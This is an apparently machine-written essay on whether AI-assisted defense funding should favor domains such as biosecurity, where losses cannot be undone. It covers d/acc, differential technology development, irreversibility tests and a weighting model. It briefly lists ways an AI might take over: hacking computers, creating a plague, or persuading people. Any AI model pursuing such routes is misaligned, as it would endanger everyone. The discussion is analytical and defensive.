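# Should AI defense money go first to the domains where failure cannot be undone?

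## The proposal and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence can help people defend against attacks as well as carry them out. AI models can look for flaws in computer code and write repairs, search sewage samples for the genetic traces of an unfamiliar virus, or flag a payment that looks like fraud. The governments, charities and companies that pay for such work have to decide how much to spend on each field, and in what order. Some advocates of defensive technology propose that the money go first to the fields where a successful attack does irreversible damage. Most of them favor a biosecurity-first strategy, in which defense against engineered disease has first claim on scarce defensive resources.

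A foundation might have two applicants and only enough money for one. One team would run a service that finds security holes in widely used software and proposes patches. The other would run a service that reads genetic sequences from city wastewater and raises an alarm when something new is growing fast. Both services work. If the foundation pays for pathogen detection, some hospitals will lose weeks to ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) that a patch would have stopped. If it pays for patching, an outbreak may run for weeks before anyone notices. The director owes the losing team a reason, and "disease is worse" is not enough because it leaves out how likely each attack is, how much of the risk the service would remove, and whether somebody else would have paid.

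### Defensive acceleration

Much of the present discussion goes back to *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a program he called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, as well as decentralized, democratic and differential. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto a month earlier had argued for letting markets drive technology forward. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and thinks delay does great harm. But he disagrees with Andreessen about its direction, because he does not expect the pursuit of profit to select the technologies that make people safer. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, read the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often take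 to be in tension.

To count as d/acc, a technology must help people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them, and it must do so without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks the two conditions are connected. His usual example is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion hard and so let a country with strong cantons and a weak central government survive among dangerous neighbors. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control.

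Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields. He first separates technology that works on atoms from technology that works on bits, then divides each group in two. He divides the atoms group by scale. Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he thinks people underrate its less exciting part, the power, food and communication systems that keep working when supply chains break. (He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.) Microscopic physical defense is biological and includes air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that a laboratory can design quickly. He divides the bits group by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers the cases where they agree easily, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet or flooding a website with traffic. Information defense covers cases that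 are harder to agree on, such as misleading political claims. His favorite tool for information defense is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve it. Scams fall somewhere between these two fields.

Buterin's four fields are too coarse for comparing what people can and cannot repair. He classes both theft from a wallet and an attack on a hospital's computers as cyber, though the losses differ in kind. The four fields also leave out a political danger that he describes at length as a motive for d/acc, a government whose AI surveillance keeps it in power forever. Five domains work better for this comparison, each containing many attack classes (particular kinds of attack).

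| Domain | An attack class within it | Its place in Buterin's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Ransomware against a hospital | Cyber defense |
| Financial | Theft from accounts or wallets | Cyber defense for hacking; between cyber and information for scams |
| Biological | Release of a contagious pathogen | Microscopic physical defense |
| Physical | A strike on a power grid | Large-scale physical defense |
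| Political | An election disinformation campaign; a permanent seizure of power | Information defense for disinformation; outside the four fields for seizure of power |

Buterin lists his fields but does not rank them. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he pairs each way an AI might take over the world with a defense. The AI could hack computers (cyber), create a plague (biology), or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another (information). Biology gets the most vivid treatment, an imagined outbreak in 2042 that air filters, pocket virus testers and masks bring to an end. Readers would have to infer any ranking from passages like that one. When he writes of traps that humanity could not climb out of, he mostly has superintelligent AI in mind rather than disease. In *My techno-optimism*, he remarks that an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war would leave islands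 of civilization able to pick up the pieces, which makes him harder to cite in support of putting biosecurity first.

The pressure to rank these defenses comes from the objection Buterin found most compelling of those he heard. Society can build all of them if very capable AI is fifty years away, but probably not if it is three years away. In *d/acc: one year later*, he responded by looking for ways to gain time. He favored legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He did not pursue another possible response, which is to decide which defenses to build first.

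He came close to it when he discussed funding. He argued that people answer global questions badly, citing a study in which respondents offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. So he proposed a scheme in which judges answer only local questions, such as whether project A or project B is more valuable to outcome C. Choosing between a code patcher and a pathogen detector looks like a local question, but it has no agreed outcome C because the patcher mostly protects machines and records while the detector protects lives. Ranking by irreversibility is an attempt to provide that outcome.

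### Differential technology development

The idea behind d/acc is at least twenty years older than the name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics to come early, and biological weapons to come as late as possible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much earlier example in the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make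 aggression impractical.

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including Anders Sandberg, developed the idea into a principle for research policy. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay that compares several such proposals, quotes a definition that names three kinds of technology to advance early. A defensive technology reduces the harm that another technology can do, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A safety technology makes a risky technology safer to use. A substitute provides a similar benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

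Buterin calls d/acc a re-branding of Bostrom's older idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Because of this change in emphasis, d/acc puts most of its effort into acceleration, while Bostrom asked for braking as well. It also leads Buterin to count central surveillance among the dangers, whereas Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it helps governments enforce rules.

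Under both programs, a funder would develop a defense before the attack it is meant to counter, but neither program settles which of two defenses to buy. Bostrom comes nearest to an answer with his "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster, meaning a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The rule gives priority to the largest irreversible loss. It offers little help in choosing among defenses against smaller disasters, such as the destruction of a power grid or an epidemic that kills a million people and then stops.

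### Bounded services

Neither of the foundation's two applicants needs an AI that acts on its own initiative. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why this might hold for advanced AI in general. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals, and proposed describing AI systems by the tasks they perform for people. He expected progress to bring an ever wider range of such services. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, returns another, and stops. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its output, and it could hold more of that knowledge than any human translator, but the task doesn't require it to make plans about the world.

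A bounded service in this sense is an AI system that does one defined task with limited inputs, outputs and authority. These limits don't restrict how much the underlying model knows. The code patcher might read one software project and its bug reports and return a proposed change with test results, while a human engineer decides whether to publish it. The pathogen detector might read sequence data and return an alert, but it would have no power to close a school.

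For several reasons, defense is more likely to come from a collection of such services than from one general agent. Drexler points out that a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release. He also notes that engineers already build complex services out of simpler ones, some of which only coordinate the others. Different owners can run different services, which fits d/acc's aim of avoiding central control, and Buterin also prefers AI tools to highly autonomous agents. A funder can buy services one at a time, with people deciding what to protect next, whereas a general agent told only to keep everyone safe would make many of those decisions itself.

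Bounded services can still do harm. Drexler allows that AI services could empower bad actors. For example, a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to an attacker until someone fixes the flaws. Narrow services can also miss threats that span more than one of them. If an intruder breaks into a laboratory's computers to order dangerous DNA, the code patcher may classify the break-in as an ordinary intrusion, while the DNA screener may classify the purchase as a normal order from a trusted customer. Someone has to build a link between the two services, and that work also needs funding.

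### The offense-defense balance

Buterin describes the contest between attack and defense in words, but a ratio makes it easier to handle. The offense-defense balance is the cost of a given attack divided by the cost of stopping it:

balance = cost of the attack ÷ cost of stopping it

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a criminal spends $2,000 on breaking into a company and that the company would have to spend $100,000 to keep him out. The balance is $2,000 divided by $100,000, or 0.02. If a patching service lowers the company's cost to $1,000, the balance rises to 2, and the criminal must now spend more than the company. Values below 1 favor offense, and values above 1 favor defense. d/acc is a search for technologies that raise this number.

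The ratio depends on the class of attack and on the standard of success, since stopping nine attempts in ten costs less than stopping all of them. It doesn't measure how large the damage is or whether anyone can repair it. An attack on an online shop and the release of a virus could both have a ratio of 0.02, although the damage to the shop is much easier to repair. A funder therefore needs a separate measure of irreversibility alongside the ratio.

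### What is scarce

Money is the easiest defensive resource to move, since a foundation can shift a grant from software security to sewage monitoring at its next meeting. Specialists are harder to move because a security engineer cannot take over a virologist's work, so most security engineers would stay in their field even if biology came first. Access to the strongest AI models is scarce wherever their developers ration computing time or restrict sensitive work in security and biology.

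Institutional attention can also run short. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Buterin said Covid ended as a media event on February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After that, he said, vaccine programs stalled and hardly anyone installed the air cleaning that experts agreed was worthwhile, although the neglected measures needed perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. That figure is a guess made in conversation, but if it is anywhere near right, lack of attention was a bigger obstacle than lack of money, and a larger grant budget for biology would not have fixed the problem by itself.

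### Two separate claims

The case for putting irreversible domains first contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that domains can be ranked by irreversibility, with biological attacks, for instance, causing a larger share of irreversible loss than cyber attacks. A loss is irreversible, roughly, if no effort can make up for it in time to matter to the people who suffer it. The second claim is that this ranking should change what people build first.

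Evidence about damage and recovery is relevant to how the domains are ranked. The ranking could fail if types of attack within a domain differ more than the domains do. For example, a cyber attack that delays ambulances can kill people, while a small release of a treatable bacterium may kill nobody.

Someone who accepts the ranking in full can still fund the code patcher, because the ranking alone does not determine how to spend the money. The pathogen detector might add little to what health agencies already run, in which case its tractability is low, meaning that an extra dollar removes little risk. Governments might also already pay for detection, making the problem less neglected than patching. Conversely, the director of the foundation could decide that whole domains cannot be ranked and still base her choice on irreversibility, because she is comparing two particular services and can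 ask what would stay broken without each one.

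## What makes a loss irreversible

A loss is irreversible if no available effort can repair or replace what was lost within the period that matters to those who bear the loss. Otherwise, it is recoverable. To apply this definition, a funder has to specify what was lost, who bears the loss, and how long they can wait.

The word "irreversible" alone leaves all three open, so it can't rank anything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible under some description. If someone plays tennis instead of working, that afternoon is gone forever. "Any death, of any living creature, is irreversible," he wrote, adding that the same is true of rocks and refrigerators. A funder who asks only whether an attack causes something irreversible will find that every attack does, and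 will rank ransomware that wastes a clerk's afternoon equally with a plague. Sunstein suggested placing losses on a continuum according to what it would cost to undo them. People can restore a lost forest at great expense, but no amount of money can bring back the dead.

Climate scientists deal with the same problem by fixing a time scale. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, a glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. An earlier IPCC definition, which appears in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the damaged state. The newer definition suits attacks better. Ransomware can lock a company's files in minutes and take weeks to clear, so the earlier definition would make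 almost every successful cyber attack irreversible. Both definitions count only natural recovery, but a definition for attacks has to include deliberate repair.

### Large, fast and hard-to-prevent losses

A loss can be irreversible without being large, though people sometimes use the word to mean "very large." Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which is gone for good once pulled but doesn't warrant a protective policy. He thinks that irreversibility, in the ordinary sense of the word, makes a serious harm more serious. He compares it to the rule American courts apply before granting a preliminary injunction, which requires the harm to be both serious and irreparable. His earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones.

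An irreversible loss counts for more than its size alone when the decision-maker expects to learn more later. Sunstein takes his example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the officials preserve the forest, they can still log it if they later learn that the timber was worth more, but they can't undo logging. It is therefore worth paying something to keep the choice open, and economists call the value of this flexibility "option value". Sunstein warns that every option may involve irreversible losses, because money spent on precautions can't be recovered either. Establishing that a loss is irreversible therefore doesn't settle how much extra it should count (the irreversibility weight).

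OpenAI's published thresholds for harm are mostly about size. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), written to decide which AI capabilities need special safeguards, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. A disaster could meet either threshold by destroying only property that can be rebuilt.

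Speed is also distinct from irreversibility. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists features that contribute to a systemic risk, with separate entries for risks that can outpace efforts to contain them, risks that set off chain reactions, and risks that are "difficult or impossible to reverse". The last entry includes changes that people could remedy only with extraordinary effort, resources or time.

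OpenAI's 2025 framework called for closely tracking a capability only if, among other conditions, the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable." A sudden harm could meet this criterion even if people could repair it later, while a slow harm could meet it only if no feasible remedy existed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this criterion was the only technical explanation he could find for the company's decision to leave out persuasion. He worried that OpenAI would address such risks too late, though he saw some merit in the idea that society can muddle through a harm it can address after it starts. His concern applies to the political domain, where damage often builds up slowly. The criterion may not last, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising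 the framework.

Finally, an attack can be hard to prevent and easy to repair. Shops can't stop all shoplifting, but they can restock the shelves.

### Five tests

The simplest test is whether people can replace what was lost. They can replace money, and files if a copy exists, but not a person or a species. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that it is qualitatively distinctive, so no sum of money is equivalent to it, though its value isn't infinite. By this standard, paying a dead patient's family compensates them but doesn't undo the loss. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, added an awkward middle category, in which people can do something to restore what they had, but it isn't enough or outsiders can't tell whether it is.

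Even a replaceable thing can stay lost if attacks come faster than repairs, so another test is whether repairs can be finished before the next attack. In an invented example, each attack on a power grid destroys 10 of its 100 large transformers, and factories can deliver two a month. If attacks come once a year, the grid recovers from each one in five months. If they come every three months, only six replacements arrive between attacks, so the grid loses another four transformers each time and has none left within six years. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes the risk that capable models will automate existing kinds of cyber attack and multiply their number. This could make recoverable losses last even if no single attack does more damage. The time available for repair can also depend on who or what needs the power, since a patient on a ventilator can wait only minutes for it to return, while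 an archive can wait years.

It also matters whether a loss falls on part of a system or all of it. If one hospital loses its computers, others can take its patients and lend it staff. If every hospital loses them at once, nobody is left outside to help. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorts risks by scope, from a single person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. In the earlier *Existential Risks*, he called the worst severity "terminal" and gave death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as examples for one person. A single patient's death is therefore as severe as a loss can be, but it is narrow in scope, and the hospital that treated her continues to operate.

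Whether a loss can be undone also depends on whether the means of repair survive. A hospital hit by ransomware can restore its files if its backups are intact. If the backups are locked too, the staff may have to rebuild the records from paper. A long blackout could stop the factories that make new transformers, and an epidemic could kill the nurses who would treat the next wave of patients. Bostrom makes a similar argument about the collapse of civilization. He writes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one must explain why recovery would not occur. The destruction of the means of repair could be one explanation.

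The last test is whether anyone still has both the power and the will to repair the damage. A court might have the legal authority to annul an election but be too frightened to use it. In politics, the people who could undo a wrong are sometimes the ones who gained from it. The IPCC glossary has a related term, "lock-in", for situations in which past developments determine or constrain how institutions and technologies can develop. The will to repair damage can also fade without anyone opposing the repair. Buterin complains that hardly anyone installed air cleaning after Covid, though society still had the money and the knowledge to do it.

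A loss is recoverable only if people can replace what was lost, can do so in time, and still have the means, the power and the will to do it. A loss that fails any one of these tests is irreversible, however well it does on the others. How widely the loss spreads is not one of the tests, but it determines who suffers and how much outside help is available.

### Six hard cases

The cases below are hypothetical, and several contain more than one loss.

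| Case | Can people replace it? | Is repair quick enough? | Who bears the loss? | Do the means of repair survive? | Does anyone have the power and will? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies during a ransomware attack | Her life, no; the hospital's files, yes | For the files, if the hospital recovers before the next attack | The patient and her family; the hospital for a few weeks | Yes, if the backups are intact | Yes | Irreversible for the patient, recoverable for the hospital |
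| A bank recalls a transfer the next day | Yes | Yes | One customer | Yes, the banks' records | Yes, if the receiving bank cooperates | Recoverable |
| An intruder copies a secret | No, secrecy doesn't return | Only if the owner can make the secret useless before anyone exploits it | One person or everybody, depending on the secret | The owner's copy survives but doesn't help | The owner has the will but often lacks the power | Irreversible as a secret; the resulting harm may be recoverable |
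| A pandemic kills millions and then ends | The lives, no; the economy, yes | For the economy, if it recovers before the next pandemic | Millions of people; society for some years | Mostly | Usually, though attention fades | Irreversible for the dead, recoverable for society |
| Someone releases an organism that nobody can recall | No, if it has displaced other life | No, because it keeps spreading | Possibly the whole system | Depends on what it infects or displaces | The will may exist without the power | Irreversible |
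| A court annuls a stolen election | The office, yes; some decisions made meanwhile, no | Yes, if the court acts before the winner takes control of it | The whole country | Yes, if ballots and independent courts remain | Yes, in this case | Mostly recoverable |

When a secret is copied, the owner still has the information but no longer has exclusive control of it, and no one can make the thief forget it. Whether the harm lasts depends on whether she can make the secret useless to the thief. She can quickly change a stolen password but not her medical history. A stolen method for making a virus more contagious stays dangerous until someone develops a countermeasure, and most of the people at risk have no connection to the owner.

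The organism fails the tests most clearly, but that alone is no reason for alarm. A harmless soil microbe might do almost no damage even if nobody could ever recall it. Sunstein argues that an irreversible change justifies expensive precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, worry biologists because they might be both impossible to recall and very harmful.

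How much of the election's harm can be undone depends almost entirely on how soon a court annuls the result. If that takes six weeks, the country may have lost little besides the cost of voting again. After six years, the false winner has appointed judges and signed contracts, and he may have imprisoned or killed his opponents. Annulment would remove him from office, but it couldn't restore the lives or years lost. A funder therefore can't class an attack as recoverable merely because a formal remedy exists.

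### The limiting case

An existential catastrophe fails all the tests of reversibility. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin most of the good it might have achieved. After human extinction, nobody is left to make repairs, and no unaffected region can send help.

Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain how extinction differs from the worst disasters so far. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also end all future history. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least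 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are at stake. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation.

The calculation depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a future life counts as much as a present one. Readers who reject them can still use his definition. The pandemic in the table looks different under that definition. Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu and both world wars scarcely register on a graph of world population. Those deaths were final, but humanity as a whole recovered.

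Threats outside biology could also cause irreversible losses. Bostrom's classes of existential risk include permanent stagnation as well as extinction, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A seizure of power could therefore be irreversible without killing everyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveyed the possible definitions and found it not completely clear what the term means. One choice is whether to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. If a collapse left survivors a one in ten chance of rebuilding, most of the future's expected value would be gone but its potential would arguably remain, so the collapse could count as an existential catastrophe under the first definition but not the second.

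### Domains and attack classes

All five domains contain both reversible and irreversible losses. A cyber attack can take a shop's website offline for a day or contribute to a patient's death. A financial attack can cause a transfer that the bank recalls, or take the savings of a retired person who won't live long enough to earn them again. A biological attack may cause an infection that antibiotics cure or one that kills. Saboteurs can cut a power line that a crew repairs by evening, or destroy an ancient temple. Political losses include both an annulled election and a regime's execution of a prisoner.

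European rules already treat irreversible losses differently from reversible ones, even when the same intrusion could cause either. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a developer must report to the authorities within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

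A funder can still compare domains, but only by adding up the attack classes inside them. The expected loss from an attack class is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of the loss, summed over the outcomes. One way to compare domains is by the share of this loss that is irreversible:

irreversible share = expected irreversible loss ÷ expected total loss

The table below gives invented figures for two attack classes in each of two domains, in arbitrary units of loss per year.

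| Attack class | Domain | Expected total loss | Irreversible part | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against shops | Cyber | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Ransomware against hospitals | Cyber | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Release of a treatable bacterium | Biological | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Release of a contagious pathogen | Biological | 30 | 28 | 93% |

Putting deaths and lost income into one unit is contestable. Sunstein thinks people distort their considered judgments when they measure different goods on a single scale, and a cautious funder might count lives and money separately. But whatever the unit, the domain with the larger share of irreversible loss can have less irreversible loss in total. In the example, 30 of the 50 units of loss in biology are irreversible (60 percent), compared with 40 of 1,000 in cyber (4 percent).

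The funder can set priorities better by attack class than by either domain figure. Hospital ransomware ranks first by amount of irreversible loss and the contagious pathogen second, while ranking by share reverses their order. Both rankings put hospital ransomware, with 40 units of irreversible loss, above the treatable bacterium, with 2, but a "biology first" rule would have her fund defenses against the bacterium first.

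## The argument for defending irreversible domains first

The argument for defending irreversible domains first starts from the fact that defenders can't pay for every defense they want. They can repair the damage from a recoverable failure, work out what went wrong and do better next time, but they can't restore what an irreversible failure destroys, whatever they learn from it. Advocates conclude that the next dollar should go to the domain where the largest share of the expected loss is irreversible, while defenders in the other domains learn from their mistakes.

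Bostrom gave an early version of the middle steps in *Existential Risks*. He argued that people learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, but that this can't work for a threat to the whole species because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee such a threat and pay for prevention in advance. Bostrom made this claim only about existential risks, but the argument for ranking domains extends it to whole fields, where most attacks would leave many survivors who could learn from them.

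The premise that money is scarce is the safest one in the argument, but scarcity forces a choice only between defenses that don't overlap. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Those clinics and laboratories would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, so a funder who pays for them doesn't have to choose among the three.

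### What defenders learn from failure

There is some evidence that defenders learn from failures. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more effectively from failures than from successes and retained the knowledge longer. In a press release about the study, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010), Desai compared two Space Shuttle flights. On one, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster of Atlantis, but the mission succeeded and hardly anyone investigated. Soon afterward, another piece broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost. The investigation led to 29 recommended changes.

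But failure may teach less than such studies suggest. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested a common statistical method that predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. They generated 1,000 random attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning took place. The method still produced significant evidence of learning from failure, because any run of successes between two failures ends in a failure. The risk therefore seems to rise as successes accumulate and drop after each failure, which makes the failure look like the cause of the improvement.

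When Bennett and Snyder applied a corrected method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failed operations. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the common method, but they didn't rerun it, so its result is in doubt but not refuted. They also cite interviews in which executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of their organizations' failures deserved blame, but that people treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported and nobody learns from them.

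Governments can also be slow to learn, even from very large failures. Britain's public inquiry into Covid found a failure to learn fully from past emergency exercises and outbreaks, according to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organizations in England. The UK Government (2026) published its response to the inquiry's second report six years after the country's first lockdown.

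The argument for putting irreversible domains first depends on discounting recoverable losses because defenders learn from them, so it is weaker if defenders learn little. Suppose a hospital loses its files to ransomware, changes nothing, and loses them again the next year. The hospital didn't learn from the first attack, so a funder has no reason to discount its losses, which grow with each attack.

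The premise that lessons from irreversible failures come too late depends on who needs to learn them. The Columbia disaster killed seven astronauts, but NASA learned more from it than from the repairable damage to Atlantis. Desai also credits airlines with learning from their accidents. Deaths are irreversible, but other people can still learn from them. The premise holds fully only when the loss leaves no one to apply the lesson, as extinction would, or leaves the survivors powerless to apply it, as a permanent dictatorship might.

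Some disasters fall between these extremes because they leave too little time to learn. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) note that a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone recognizes the danger, and that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. In both cases, survivors of the first damage might understand what went wrong but not have time to act on it.

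Defenders can also learn without suffering a catastrophe, for example from near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster, as it did for Atlantis. But *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer afterward. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied the effect using a household and a cruise threatened by hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Its abstract, reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks.

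Exercises are another substitute for real failures. In 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a deadly flu pandemic, and the final report found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for a severe one. The Covid inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government, according to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine. The inquiry has since recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2024).

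If exercises worked well, they would help most in the domains where a real failure can't be undone, and those domains would need less extra weight. The argument for extra weight is strongest where real failures change behavior but substitutes, such as exercises, don't. The two shuttle flights fit this pattern, but the liver transplants provide no evidence that real failures change behavior much.

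### From shares to dollars

Even if all the premises about learning were true, it wouldn't follow that the next dollar should go to the domain with the highest irreversible share. In the earlier example, biology had the higher share but the smaller amount of irreversible loss. Neither figure measures how much of that loss a dollar would prevent.

For a funder, the value of a dollar spent on defense is:

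value of a dollar = reduction in recoverable loss + w × reduction in irreversible loss

Here w is the irreversibility weight. If w is 1, the funder treats recoverable and irreversible losses alike. If w is 10, she would accept up to $10 of recoverable loss to prevent $1 of irreversible loss.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on one of two services. All the figures in this example are invented. Cyber attacks cause an expected loss of $200 billion a year, and the cyber service would cut it by 2 percent, or $4 billion. Only 1 percent of the prevented loss would have been irreversible, so the service would prevent $3.96 billion of recoverable loss and $0.04 billion of irreversible loss. Biological attacks cause an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and the biological service would cut it by 1 percent, or $1 billion. Half of the prevented loss would have been irreversible, so the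 service would prevent $0.5 billion each of recoverable and irreversible loss.

Since both services cost the same, she can compare the totals. The biology service is the better purchase only if 0.5 + 0.5w is greater than 3.96 + 0.04w. This simplifies to 0.46w > 3.46, so the weight w must exceed about 7.5. With any smaller weight, the cyber service is the better purchase, even though biology's irreversible share is 50 times higher than cyber's.

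The required weight rises quickly if the biological service is less effective. If it cuts the loss by 0.2 percent, it prevents $0.1 billion of each kind of loss, and w must exceed about 64. If it cuts the loss by 0.08 percent, it prevents $0.04 billion of irreversible loss, the same as the cyber service, and far less recoverable loss. At or below 0.08 percent, no weight is large enough to rank the biological service first.

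| Service costing $100 million | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 10 | Value if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, cutting the loss by 2% | $4.00bn | $4.36bn | $7.96bn |
| Biological, cutting the loss by 1% | $1.00bn | $5.50bn | $50.50bn |
| Biological, cutting the loss by 0.2% | $0.20bn | $1.10bn | $10.10bn |
| Biological, cutting the loss by 0.08% | $0.08bn | $0.44bn | $4.04bn |

The calculation assumes that each service prevents recoverable and irreversible losses in the proportion in which they occur in its domain, but real services can be more selective. If the funder aimed the cyber service at hospitals, so that 10 percent of the $4 billion it saved was irreversible loss, the weight on such losses would have to exceed 31, instead of 7.5, for biology to come first.

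The answer can also change after the first purchase. Suppose the funder buys the cyber service, and another $100 million of cyber spending would cut the original loss by only 0.4 percent, or $0.8 billion. The biological service, which saves $1 billion, is now the better purchase even with a weight of 1. She would fund biology second because the best cyber opportunities were already funded, not because of irreversibility.

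### Counting permanent harm only once

A weight of 7.5 may be low for a failure that can never be undone, depending on what the loss figure already includes.

Suppose an attack closes a bridge worth $10 million a year to the town that uses it. If engineers reopen it after a month, the town loses less than $1 million. If nobody ever rebuilds it and the town would have used it for another 30 years, the loss is about $300 million, without discounting future years. The second figure is larger only because the loss is permanent, so a funder who multiplies it by 10 for being irreversible counts the permanence twice.

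A funder can make the same error with deaths. Sunstein points out that pollution that kills 200 people does more serious harm than pollution that makes 200 people ill. But a funder who values preventing a death more than preventing an illness has already counted this difference, and she shouldn't apply another multiplier to deaths.

If the loss figure already includes permanent harm, the weight may stand only for lost learning and lost options (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known). A simple model suggests how large the learning part could be. Suppose that each dollar of recoverable loss teaches defenders enough to prevent x dollars of later loss, while irreversible losses teach them nothing. The net cost of a dollar of recoverable loss is then 1 − x, so:

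w = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

If the lessons from a failure offset 30 percent of the loss, w is about 1.4. For w to reach 7.5, they would have to offset about 87 percent, and for w to reach 64, more than 98 percent. Offsets that large seem unlikely, given the mixed evidence that organizations learn from failure at all. The weight w would be even lower if survivors learned from irreversible losses, as NASA did.

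Lost options could add to the weight, but Sunstein gives no general figure for how much and writes that the amount depends on the details. He also doesn't think any particular policy follows from his view that some losses are different in kind from any sum of money. A funder can believe that no payment makes up for an extinct species and still have no reason to choose a weight of 10 over 1,000.

Advocates of a high weight could reply that it makes up for the large amount of permanent harm that real loss figures leave out. An estimate based on insurance claims and lost output, for example, may omit the dead and everyone who would have been born later. But it is better to add the missing harm to the loss figure itself, because a single weight applies equally to every irreversible loss, from a company's only copy of its sales records to a species.

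### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

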